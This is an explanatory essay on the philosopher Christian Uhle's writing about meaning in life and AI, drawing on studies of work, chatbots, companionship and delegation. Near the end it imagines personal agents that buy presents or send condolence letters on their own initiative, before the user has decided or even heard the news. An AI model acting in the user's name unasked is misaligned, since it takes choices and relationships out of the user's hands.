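# Christian Uhle on AI and the meaning of human life

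## Who is Christian Uhle, and what does he mean by a meaningful life?

Christian Uhle (born 1988) is a philosopher in Berlin who writes for the general public about the meaning of life and, more recently, about artificial intelligence. He studied philosophy and physics in Münster and took a master's degree in philosophy at the Humboldt-Universität in Berlin, according to The Org's profile *Christian Uhle*. He researched social change as an academic and worked at two environmental research organisations, the Institut für ökologische Wirtschaftsforschung and adelphi. Since 2015 he has worked independently, giving public lectures and workshops, and he was philosophical adviser to "Streetphilosophy", a series on the Franco-German television channel arte. S. Fischer published his books *Wozu das alles?* in April 2022 and *Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben* ("Artificial Intelligence and Real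 Life") in October 2024. In 2023 he began teaching at KIT, the technical university in Karlsruhe, on how digitalisation and AI affect meaning in life.

The 2022 book is Uhle's main treatment of what makes a life meaningful. Its title translates literally as "What is all this for?", and its subtitle describes a philosophical journey to the *Sinn* (meaning, sense or point) of life. S. Fischer presents it to foreign publishers as *What's it all about?* (2022), which omits the "for". This matters a little, because asking what something is for means asking about its purpose, which is only one of the things people seek when they look for meaning.

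### Meaning, happiness and moral goodness

The question of life's meaning is comparatively recent. In LMU's *On the search for the meaning of life* (2026), an interview with two philosophers at the University of Munich, Christof Rapp traces the German phrase to Kant and Fichte in the late eighteenth century. An early English use appears in an 1834 novel by Thomas Carlyle, where an eccentric German scholar asks the question. Rapp credits the phrase's popularity to Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that the will drives people towards goals that leave them frustrated once they reach them. From the mid-nineteenth century, many writers tried to show, against Schopenhauer, that life is worth affirming. The existentialists later rejected the idea of a given meaning and left people to define their own.

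Philosophers now often distinguish the meaning of life, which is the point, if any, of human existence as a whole, from meaning in life, which is what makes one person's life or activity meaningful regardless of that larger point. A nurse can be sure that her work is worth doing and have no opinion about why human beings exist. Rapp thinks that only the question about individual lives has an answer. A can opener has a purpose because a manufacturer gave it one, and he asks who could have done the same for humans. To answer that God did, one must also assume that God wants to assign a purpose and that people would recognise and accept it.

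Some in the field still pursue the larger question. Thies (2019), in *Wer fragt nach dem Sinn des Lebens*, treats it as central to modern metaphysics because, he argues, people trying to understand things keep reasoning until they ask about the deepest meaning of all. He words the question at one point as "Was bedeutet das alles?" ("What does all this mean?"), which is very close to Uhle's title. Rivka Weinberg distinguishes ultimate, everyday and cosmic meaning. Smilansky, reviewing her *The Meaning of It All* (2026), calls this typology a significant contribution.

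Meaning is also different from happiness. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child is not enjoying it, yet few parents would call the night pointless. Meaning differs from moral goodness too. Handing in a lost wallet is right, but it hardly gives anyone's life a meaning. Thirty years of learning the cello might, although no duty requires it. Rapp accordingly treats pleasure, morality and meaning as separate dimensions of value in a good life. Monika Betzler, the other philosopher in the interview, agrees that a good life is a broader notion than a meaningful one.

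It is hard to tell how firmly Uhle holds to these distinctions. In its description of his book, S. Fischer puts the question of what it is all about next to the question of what "makes for a good life", as if they were the same. It also announces new perspectives on the meaning of life but ends with a claim about finding meaning in life. The German National Library catalogued the book under *Lebenssinn* (meaning in life), *Lebensführung* (the conduct of life) and philosophy, which fits the practical reading better. On balance, the book seems to be about meaning in life, although its title fits the bigger question of the meaning of life.

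### The argument of "Wozu das alles?"

Uhle starts from the situations in which people ask about the meaning of life. According to S. Fischer, most people face the question when they confront death, fate or a crisis such as the pandemic, or, more ordinarily, at work. Betzler says much the same in the LMU interview, observing that people take stock when they fall seriously ill, grow old or lose a job. This makes the question practical from the start. Someone who asks it after losing a job wants to know what is still worth doing, which a theory about the origin of the universe would do little to answer.

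S. Fischer writes that offers of meaning are appearing everywhere, while people find it harder to find their way among them and to tell well-founded answers from nonsense. Uhle proposes philosophy as a guide. If some of these offers are nonsense, then people can be wrong about what is meaningful, and Uhle needs a standard for judging the answers.

Uhle draws on current research in philosophy, psychology and sociology. The claim by his publisher, S. Fischer, that he is the first to bring the three together is best read as advertising, but the combination makes sense for his project. Psychologists can find out what people experience as meaningful, and sociologists can study the conditions under which they do. It would fall to philosophy to judge whether these experiences are well founded, since neither kind of finding shows that. This division of labour is inferred, because the publisher names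 the three disciplines without saying what Uhle takes from each.

In June 2023, Uhle told Verena Hefti, host of the podcast Big Careers, Small Children, that we all experience "different types of meaning" and all have "different sources of meaning". The episode was titled *How to Find Meaning in Both Life & Work*. In the ordinary sense of the words, a source is where meaning comes from, such as a friendship or a job, and a type is the kind of meaning someone gets from it. To use an example that is not Uhle's, two teachers at the same school could share a source but differ in type if one values being useful and the other values belonging to the place. Uhle may mean that each person's life contains several kinds of meaning or that the kinds differ from person to person, and he may well mean both. Neither the episode's notes nor S. Fischer's description lists the types or sources.

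The boldest claim in the publisher's account is that every one of us can find meaning in life. S. Fischer gives no argument for it, but one can again be reconstructed from the remark about different sources of meaning. If meaning has many sources, people who retire or leave a church can still find it elsewhere, which they couldn't do if it came only from work or only from religious faith. The same reasoning would let Uhle leave open whether life has a cosmic purpose. The publisher's account doesn't give his position on that, but if meaning depended on a purpose that only believers accept, it would be hard to maintain that everyone can find it.

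Betzler's remarks in the LMU interview raise some doubt about the promise. She says that external factors such as health, luck and social standing can help, hinder or even prevent the search for meaning. People who belong to a marginalised group and get no respect, she says, may find it hard to see value in themselves, and therefore in their actions and goals. Betzler could agree with Uhle if he means only that no type of person is shut out in principle. The claim that anyone can find meaning under present conditions is much stronger, and probably too strong. Uhle's use of sociology gives some reason to think he takes such conditions seriously, but it does not show which claim he is making.

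### Meaning at work

Jobs are a test of the view, because many people spend most of their waking hours in them. The notes to the episode of Big Careers, Small Children list the questions of why so many jobs are unfulfilling and what one can do about it, but do not include Uhle's answers. His remark about sources implies only that an unfulfilling job need not make for an unfulfilled life, because a job is one source of meaning among several. That is some comfort to a person with a dull job and a full life outside it. It offers less to someone whose job leaves no time or energy for anything else, and it does not explain what is wrong with the job.

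Betzler and Rapp, not Uhle, offer one possible explanation. Betzler describes a father who insists that his child become a baker and take over the family bakery. His order alone may keep the child from ever seeing the career as meaningful, although there is nothing wrong with baking. She concludes that autonomy, the freedom to choose which values to embrace, is an important condition of meaning. Rapp adds that it takes some privilege to weigh careers by how meaningful they are, and that one or two generations ago many people, especially women, could not do so. If this is right, practical advice to individuals can solve only part of the problem, because some people in unfulfilling jobs never had a choice.

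### What makes a source of meaning meaningful?

Saying that people have different sources of meaning does not explain what makes something a source. In the LMU interview, Betzler gives the example of someone who organises a whole life around counting blades of grass. The life would be coherent, and one could tell an understandable story about it, but Betzler doubts that this is enough to make it meaningful. Most readers will probably share that doubt, even if the person is entirely devoted to the task.

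Betzler herself, like Rapp, thinks meaning has both an objective and a subjective component. The activity has to be valuable, and the person has to find it so. Betzler grants that philosophers can argue about whether objective values exist, so she relies on things whose value people can fully agree on, such as volunteering to help save the rainforest or being a parent, but not counting grass. Rapp considers the subjective component just as important, because something everyone else values adds nothing to a person's sense of meaning if they see no value in it themselves.

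If anything a person experiences as meaningful is a source of meaning, then the grass counter has found one. That makes it easy to keep the promise that everyone can find meaning, but it leaves little basis for the promised distinction between well-founded answers and nonsense. If experience is not enough, Uhle needs to say what else is required, and some people who feel that their lives are meaningful will be mistaken.

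He could reply that no single formula exists. Friendship and good work may matter for different reasons, just as sleep and vegetables are healthy for different reasons. This position is respectable and fits his talk of different types of meaning, but he would still need to explain why each source counts. A 494-page book could contain many such explanations, but he doesn't give one in his podcast remark.

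Other philosophers prefer a single account. Michael Zichy of the University of Bonn presented one in August 2026 at the Salzburger Hochschulwochen, a summer lecture series. *Den anderen wichtig sein* (2026), a report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, says that Zichy finds existing theories of meaning largely unsatisfactory. His own theory holds that a meaningful life combines a person's own wishes, meaningful activities and relation to other people, which the headline summarizes as being important to others. This explains why counting grass doesn't make a life meaningful, since the tally is of no use to anybody. It explains less easily how a private coin collection could, since the collection may absorb its owner for decades without doing anyone else any good. Uhle can count the collection as one more source of meaning, but he then needs a reason to exclude counting grass.

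## Why does Uhle treat AI as a question of meaning?

An AI system can do everything its makers claim and still leave its user no better off. In *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, Nyholm and Rüther (2023) imagine a day when this might be true. A smart fridge and an app choose the person's breakfast. A self-driving car suggests a stop at the gym because its seat has registered a slight weight gain. The person's job consists mostly of watching AI systems and agreeing to their recommendations. After work, an app suggests flowers for the person's partner, with a message written by a language model. The couple meet only on days when a recommender system predicts that both will be in the mood.

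Nothing breaks down on this imaginary day, and nobody is obviously wronged. Nyholm and Rüther, philosophers in Munich and Jülich, still ask whether such a life is meaningful, and many readers will hesitate to say that it is. The two philosophers observe that AI ethics has mostly dealt with privacy, biased data, physical harm and who is responsible for it. Someone could have good answers to all of these and still doubt that such a life is meaningful. To settle that doubt, we have to ask what the technology is for and whether it improves the user's life.

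Uhle seems to take it as certain that AI will change society and to ask in which direction. His publisher, S. Fischer, frames the question this way in its English description of *Artificial Intelligence and Real Life* (2024). The description says that new technologies usually come with the "glittering promise of a better future", and that Uhle looks at where AI offers real chances of a more fulfilling life and where people are "being led astray".

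A promise of this kind has a technical part and a part about value. Suppose an app sorts a user's email in ten minutes instead of an hour. An engineer can check that, but whether the user lives any better depends on how they spend the other fifty minutes and on what is worth doing, the subject of Uhle's earlier book. S. Fischer doesn't spell out this step from saved time to a better life, but any claim that a product's features lead to a fulfilling life needs a step like it.

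### A better life or a meaningful one?

The publisher words the main question differently in German and English. The German description of Uhle's book opens by asking whether AI can help us lead a better life ("ein besseres Leben"), while the English one asks about a meaningful life. AI could make life better without making it meaningful. A program that fills in tax returns improves people's lives by sparing them tedious work, but hardly anyone would say that it gave their life meaning.

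The German wording probably fits the book better. Both descriptions also mention a more fulfilling life and a good future, and the subtitle refers to orientation for a good future. But the interest in meaning also appears outside the translation. Literaturhaus Hamburg's *Philosophisches Café*, in its announcement of an evening with Uhle, says that he asks whether and how AI's promises are connected to the human longing for meaning in life and for an understanding of the world. Most likely, Uhle asks whether AI makes life better and treats meaning as a large part of the answer.

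It is less clear how much of the 2022 account he reuses. Literaturhaus Hamburg connects the new book with meaning in life, but neither it nor S. Fischer says that Uhle applies his idea of different sources of meaning to AI. The books do have a similar aim, since he wanted the 2022 book to help readers tell well-founded answers from nonsense and the 2024 book to help them tell real opportunities from false promises. If he keeps the idea of many sources, he has a good reason not to give one verdict on AI as a whole, because the same assistant might help a user's friendships and spoil their job.

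### What "real life" could mean

The German *echt* means real or genuine, and in Uhle's title it contrasts with *künstlich*, artificial. He may simply use it to mean everyday life, as opposed to speculation about what machines might become. Literaturhaus Hamburg supports this reading, describing Uhle as particularly concerned with concrete opportunities and dangers in the real world.

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, suggests a narrower view in an endorsement printed with the German description of Uhle's book. He writes that AI can and will contribute to a good life if people use it properly, and adds, with an exclamation mark, that this life is "analogue". On that reading, real life happens away from screens.

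This definition would exclude too much. Two friends who have met in an online game every Thursday for ten years have a real friendship, though little about it is analogue. According to Nyholm and Rüther, the philosopher David Chalmers goes further and holds that virtual reality can be as real as ordinary reality, and that what people do there can be just as meaningful. A more defensible contrast is between the genuine and the imitation, so that the online friendship counts as real life while a chatbot's declaration of love may not. Uhle can make that contrast without rejecting screens, and it fits well with the publisher's mention of online dating, which begins on a screen and is supposed to end in a meeting.

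### Five arguments for bringing meaning into AI ethics

Nyholm and Rüther treat meaning as a value that is good for its own sake, comes in degrees and involves an orientation towards something beyond oneself. They offer five general arguments that AI affects it.

According to one argument, a "meaningfulness gap" opens when people hand tasks they find meaningful to AI and have nothing equally meaningful to do instead. The term follows the older idea of a responsibility gap, which arises when a machine takes over a task that a human used to be responsible for. Conversely, if AI takes over tasks that people find meaningless, they can spend the time on something better.

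AI might also let people, alone or in groups, achieve worthwhile things that were beyond their abilities. The last two arguments are about relationships. People might have meaningful relationships with some chatbots or social robots if these are a kind of person. But if they only appear to be persons, users may be deceived, and may miss out on relationships with people or animals who could have given them more. Nyholm and Rüther noted in 2023 that most researchers were highly sceptical about AI persons.

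All five are conditional, so they are more useful for sorting cases than for reaching a verdict. On work, for example, Nyholm and Rüther summarise an argument by John Danaher and Nyholm that a worker achieves something only if the result is valuable and the worker plays an important part in producing it, willingly and with effort. An employee who mainly prompts and supervises an AI system may no longer meet these conditions, even if the results improve. Jilles Smids and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that AI can threaten the goods of work, including skill, recognition and autonomy, but think it can also support them, for example when workers have to learn new skills to use it.

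The promises that S. Fischer lists for Uhle's book do not include extending human abilities. That is a pity, because this may be the best case for AI. Parents who use AI to understand the research on their child's rare disease gain an ability rather than free time or company. Some critics of human enhancement, such as Michael Sandel, object that part of life's meaning comes from things we cannot control and should accept as given. Danaher replies that greater powers allow people to do more good, which is itself part of a meaningful life. His reply seems right, at least for the parents.

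### More time for what matters

The publisher S. Fischer names three promises: more time for the essentials through smart apps, more connection with other people through online dating, and round-the-clock relief and support from AI. It does not say how Uhle judges each of them, but other philosophers' arguments and some evidence from other sources give a fair idea of the arguments on both sides.

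The hope behind the first promise is easy to understand. According to Nyholm and Rüther, Danaher thinks an overwhelming number of people have reasons to hate their jobs, so losing the work to AI might free them for better things. Nyholm and Rüther say this type of argument works only if the tasks keep people from something more meaningful and AI takes over those tasks without also taking the ones people value. Arguably, people must also be able to keep the time they save.

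At work they often can't. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or roughly an hour a week. They put most of it into other work tasks, and fewer than one in ten said they took more breaks or leisure. The records showed no significant change in earnings or hours.

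The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and current AI agents can take over much longer tasks, so the time savings may well be larger now, but that alone wouldn't change who gets the saved time. More work isn't always a loss either, since a teacher might spend the hour with a struggling pupil. Literaturhaus Hamburg asks, in connection with Uhle's book, whether AI promises an exit from the hamster wheels of everyday life. For these workers the answer was mostly no. The promise is more believable for private chores, where no employer has a claim on the time, though the Danish study did not examine those.

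### More connection with other people

Online dating is a fairly good example of technology that connects people, because the app isn't meant to be a companion itself. It introduces two people who might never have met, such as a seventy-year-old widow and a man two villages away who also likes to hike. This extends what people can do, in Nyholm and Rüther's sense.

There are two reasons for doubt. The first is commercial. In a 2020 book on AI and the meaning of life, Richard David Precht argued that companies develop AI mainly to maximise profits, not to improve people's lives. Nyholm and Rüther find his book one-sided, which is somewhat fair, since he did not look for circumstances in which AI might do good. But his suspicion has some force for dating apps, because a company that depends on subscriptions loses two customers whenever a match works out. The second reason is that software can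 go on managing a relationship after it has started one. If the partner in the imaginary day learns that the affectionate message came from a menu, the message will probably mean less.

The best experimental evidence concerns chatbots, not dating apps. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, while others spoke to a chatbot that had either a neutral or an engaging voice, and the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less with other people.

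This doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but the participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It still counts against the idea that talking to a machine generally leads people back to one another. It offers little evidence about dating apps, whose promise seems sound as long as they only make introductions.

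### Relief and company around the clock

The third promise in German is "Entlastung und Begleitung". S. Fischer translates the second word as "support", but *Begleitung* also means the company of someone who goes along with you. *Entlastung*, or relief, means having less to do, so the case for it is much the same as the case for more time, but company raises the question of what an AI system can be to a person.

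In November 2026, Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Freundschaft mit KI* described Peter, a nurse from Ulm who is often alone after his shifts. His closest contact is Milui, an AI on WhatsApp. It is easy to see why this would appeal to someone who comes home when his friends are asleep or at work.

Some philosophers argue that software cannot be a friend because it cannot care about anyone. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) report the usual reply that such a relationship may be one-sided but can still involve genuine love and affection, and might even be a new kind of friendship. They also reject friendship with AI, but not because the machine doesn't care.

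The reply is right that Peter's affection can be genuine whatever Milui is. But people usually also want to matter to their friends, and one-sided affection cannot give them that. How much Peter loses also depends on what Milui replaces. He may lose nothing if he would otherwise be alone, but if he stops ringing a colleague because Milui is less trouble, he has exchanged a friendship for something that is probably worth less. The title of Uhle's book suggests, though only weakly, that he would share this worry.

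The publisher also wrote in 2024 that virtual partners were "no longer niche phenomena". That was probably premature, since Johannes Kuhn's article for the Goethe-Institut, *Artificial empathy*, describes AI companions as a growing but still niche phenomenon.

### The personal AI has arrived for some

S. Fischer's description of the book opens by predicting that a personal AI will soon accompany us through everyday life. Two years later, such products are available. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, 2026, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using any accounts the user has connected. Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse,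 in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026).

That is fast growth, but it is still about one person in forty in the two countries, and someone who sets up an account may never use it again. So the forecast was right about the technology and its timing, but its "we" is still an exaggeration.

These agents also make Uhle's question more pressing. People choose each time to ask a chatbot for something, but an agent that acts unprompted may have bought a birthday present before its user has considered whether choosing it was a chore or part of the friendship.

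### How reviewers received the book

S. Fischer quotes three reviews, all favourable, as one would expect from a publisher. Ulla Jürgensonn of the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger praises Uhle for explaining complex matters clearly and calmly. Vera Linß of Deutschlandfunk Kultur calls the book very inspiring and says it helps get the debate going. Marie-Luise Goldmann of Welt am Sonntag finds Uhle entertaining and unbiased as he dissects well-known promises about AI and considers how far they could improve the world.

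Most of the praise is for Uhle's writing. Goldmann says the most about his method, and her description suggests that he examines the promises separately rather than condemning or welcoming AI as a whole. That would set him apart from Precht. In 2023 Nyholm and Rüther knew of only two books on AI and meaning in life, Precht's and Danaher's *Automation and Utopia*, and preferred Danaher's because he asks what technologies can and cannot do for particular goods. Uhle's method, as Goldmann describes it, is closer to Danaher's.

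Grunwald's endorsement is warmer than the reviews, but he works at KIT, where Uhle teaches, which is a reason to discount it a little. He calls Uhle expert, philosophically up to date and always easy to follow. He also predicts that AI "will" contribute to a good life if people use it properly, which is a bolder claim than any in the publisher's description. The Danish workers may have used their chatbots properly, but very little of the time they saved became free time.

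## What does Uhle say people should keep doing themselves?

Any list of what Uhle thinks people should keep doing themselves is a reconstruction. The description of his 2024 book by its publisher, S. Fischer, covers his questions more than his advice, and names no activity that readers should keep for themselves or gladly give away. In its announcement, Literaturhaus Hamburg raises the related question of how people can make AI technologies their own without being controlled by them, but doesn't give Uhle's answer.

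One of the promises Uhle examines contains a rough answer. Anyone who advertises an app with "more time for the essentials" assumes that some activities are essential and that users will keep doing these themselves while the app does the rest. But the promise of company around the clock conflicts with this, because most people would count company among the essentials. A man gains something by letting an app sort his email so that he can see more of his sister, but if he then lets it write to her too, it is no longer clear what he was saving the time for. To judge such promises, Uhle needs a way to tell the essentials from the rest.

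### Two reasons to keep a task

People may refuse to hand a task to AI because they think AI does it badly, or because they think doing it themselves is part of the point. One hiker won't let a chatbot plan her route because it once sent her along a path that no longer exists. She should change her mind when the chatbot becomes reliable. Another hiker likes to spend a winter evening studying the map, so a better chatbot gives him no reason to stop planning his own routes.

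Complaints about the quality of AI's work would last longer if there were things AI could never do. Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon (2023), three members of the German Ethics Council, told a press conference that human reason is inseparable from the body. If they are right, software without a body doesn't reason as humans do. But this is still a claim about what AI can do, and it settles fewer cases than one might expect, because a system can often produce a good result without reasoning like a human, as a pocket calculator does when it adds.

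The promises that S. Fischer lists can be sorted in this way, although Uhle doesn't do so himself. Comparing electricity tariffs raises only the question of quality, and most people would happily leave it to any system that got the numbers right. In online dating, people can delegate the search but not the date itself, which consists of two people meeting. Company is harder to classify, because next year's model may satisfy a user who finds a chatbot a poor listener, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a friend to choose to spend time with him.

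### The argument from doing it oneself

The idea that doing something oneself can be part of its point leads to a short argument:

1. Some activities matter partly because a particular person does them.
2. Handing such an activity to AI delivers the result without that person doing it.
3. So handing it over can take away some of the meaning, even when the result is better.

Uhle may not accept this argument. His closest statement, made on Big Careers, Small Children in June 2023, is that people have different sources of meaning. If an activity is one of someone's sources, they lose something by giving it up. But he didn't say whether the meaning comes from doing the activity or from what it achieves, and the first premise depends on which it is. The second premise only describes delegation. The conclusion fits S. Fischer's warning that AI's promises sometimes lead people astray, but the warning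 could equally refer to promises that fail for other reasons. Nyholm and Rüther's meaningfulness gap is closer to the conclusion, and the argument adds an explanation of why a task can lose its meaning for someone even though the machine does it well.

The first premise is easiest to accept for activities that only count if a particular person does them. If Anna's assistant apologises to her neighbour without her knowledge, Anna hasn't apologised, however good the wording is. Other activities can go well without a particular person but mean more when that person does them. Most grandfathers would rather have a birthday cake baked by their ten-year-old granddaughter than one from a bakery, even though the bakery's is probably better.

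For many activities the premise is false, or true but unimportant. A mother whose son has cut his leg takes him to whoever can stitch it best, rather than stitching it herself to show that she loves him, because he needs the leg to heal. The argument therefore shows that something is lost when people hand over an activity, but not that they should never hand it over. The more somebody depends on the result, the less that loss should count.

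The second premise is a little too simple, because people can delegate part of an activity. A man preparing a speech for his daughter's wedding can ask AI for a joke, an outline or the whole speech, and each leaves him less of the work to do. There is no exact point at which the speech stops being his, but he has clearly delegated too much if he first reads it while giving it at the wedding.

### A letter to a grieving friend

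The argument is most interesting when AI does the job better than the person would. A letter of condolence illustrates this well, though the example isn't Uhle's.

Suppose Maren's friend Jonas has lost his brother. She asks a chatbot for a condolence letter and gets two generic paragraphs about an inspiring journey and the healing power of time. She deletes them and writes the letter herself. The chatbot's letter was bad, so she doesn't need a philosophical argument to justify writing her own.

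Suppose that a newer system can read ten years of her messages. It finds the night when the brother drove the two of them home through the snow and sang the whole way, and it describes this more tactfully than Maren could. Her own drafts are stiff. If quality was her only reason for writing the letter herself, she should send the system's version.

Many people would still hesitate, and the argument helps to explain why. Jonas will take the letter as a sign that Maren sat down and thought about his brother, but she actually pressed a button between two meetings. The same words will probably comfort him less if he finds out, and if he doesn't, his comfort is real but rests partly on a mistake. Maren has missed something too. An hour of looking for the right words would have been unpleasant, but it is one of the few things she can do for Jonas, and it would have been her own way of mourning.

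People have always borrowed words for such occasions, for example by buying printed cards. Nobody feels cheated by a printed card, because it is openly somebody else's text, and the person who receives it looks for the two handwritten lines underneath. So the comparison supports using help, as long as Maren doesn't mislead Jonas about what she did. She could write her stiff letter and ask the system whether any sentence might hurt him. If she were writing in her third language, AI might even help her say more of what she thinks.

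At the other extreme, an agent with access to Maren's accounts might read the death notice and send the letter before she has heard the news. Jonas would receive a beautiful letter, but Maren would not have offered him any condolences.

### Students who outsource their thinking

It matters even more that students write their essays themselves, because the finished essays are worth so little. A second-year student's essay on Kant may have only one reader, who already knows Kant's work.

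In Handling Ideas' *Philosophie studieren mit KI* (2026), a guide for students and colleagues, the philosopher Martin Lenz argues that rules about AI need reasons. He asks what students should learn in a particular course, which activity an essay or presentation should make possible, and whether AI supports or hinders that learning. He doesn't want to justify a ban by calling AI use cheating. He points to a similar MIT recommendation to tie the rules to each course's goals and have teachers explain the rules to students.

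By this test, the same use of AI can be harmless in one course and self-defeating in another. A student who has AI translate a page of Aristotle gets nothing out of a Greek class, but the translation might be quite useful in a seminar on friendship. Lenz therefore considers some uses problematic and others sensible or at least unproblematic. He offers this as a personal suggestion, not as regulations.

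John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed conditions for achievement for workers that only partly fit these students. The conditions require a valuable result, but even an honest student essay is rarely one, and honest students mostly gain an ability from writing it.

Unlike Maren, they write to become people who can think an argument through. If a harmless shortcut gave them the same ability, they would lose much of their reason to write. A shortcut is no use to Maren, because part of what Jonas values is that she took the trouble.

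### Is it enough to keep doing things?

The philosopher Harvey Lederman fears a world in which machines do all our work. A carpenter could still build tables if they wanted to, but nobody would need them, since machines would supply better ones for less. This is a problem for anyone who advises people simply to hold on to the activities that matter to them, because being needed may have been much of what made the carpenter's work worth doing.

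The best reply is that people often need a particular person and not just a service. Jonas still needs his friends even if a machine can write him a better letter than any of them could. A village choir with only one bass needs him on Thursday evening, though every singer owns better recordings of the same music.

This works for friends, relatives and choirs, but much less well for strangers. Passengers rarely need a particular bus driver, and they won't need one at all once the bus drives itself. Lederman's worry still applies to the many people who feel useful because of jobs like that.

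They might hope to find meaning elsewhere, and Uhle's remark about different sources of meaning seems to encourage this. According to a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, however, meaning found outside work doesn't make up for meaning lost in it. The objection has some force, because a former driver who now has time to coach a football team has gained something, but not the same meaning he had when he drove ninety people to work every morning.

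Even if this is true, the driver's life as a whole may be as meaningful as before. A woman who moves abroad loses the daily company of her old friends and may find new ones. The new friends don't replace the old, but her life can be just as full. If meaning comes in degrees, as Nyholm and Rüther hold, the same could be true of the driver. So the denial is right if it means that the loss remains, but too pessimistic if it means that nobody can recover from such a loss. How many drivers would recover probably depends on their money, their health and what their town has to offer.

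None of this weakens the argument for doing things oneself. If anything, the *AI & Society* paper's claim strengthens it, because if the claim is right, the free time AI creates is a poor reason to take away work that people value.

### Who decides what to delegate?

Maren can decide for herself how to write to Jonas, and a law against AI condolences would be absurd. But her choice depends somewhat on what other people do. Once AI writes most condolence letters, Jonas can't tell that Maren wrote hers herself, and her hour of work no longer shows him what it used to, though she could ring him instead.

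A contributor to the Akademie der Wissenschaften in Hamburg's *Macht uns KI freier oder schafft sie neue Zwänge und Ungleichheiten* believes that people's freedom to use or refuse a technology in everyday life depends heavily on which tasks they find meaning in. At work, someone else often makes that decision, and economic pressure can obscure how much it matters. The contributor gives the example of newspapers, which may need language models to stay competitive, although the models could make it harder to report with nuance and in an individual style. A reporter who loves writing her own sentences can't easily defend that part of her job alone if rival papers publish in ten minutes.

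Literaturhaus Hamburg mentions that some people expect AI to bring a revolution in freedom, while others expect it to leave people with less say over their lives. Both could be right in the newsroom, where the newspaper's owner gets more articles but the reporter no longer gets to write them. Buyx and colleagues note that a technology can open up new possibilities for action and restrict them elsewhere or for other people. The argument for doing things oneself is easiest to apply when the person who delegates an activity is also the one who loses it. But employers can delegate activities that only their employees valued, and then telling individuals to choose wisely doesn't help much.

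It is unclear what Uhle thinks employers, technology companies or the state should do. S. Fischer mentions no demands on any of them. The 2023 podcast notes include the question of what "you" can do about unfulfilling work, which suggests advice for individuals. But he used to research social change, so he is unlikely to think that everything depends on personal choices.

Shared rules would need reasons, as Lenz says of the rules for students, and workers' enjoyment of a task won't always be a good enough reason. Patients would hardly accept a less reliable diagnosis so that a radiologist can find her work fulfilling. Rules are easier to defend when the people the work is for also care who does it. For example, a hospital could let AI draft discharge letters but still require a doctor to tell a family that someone has died.
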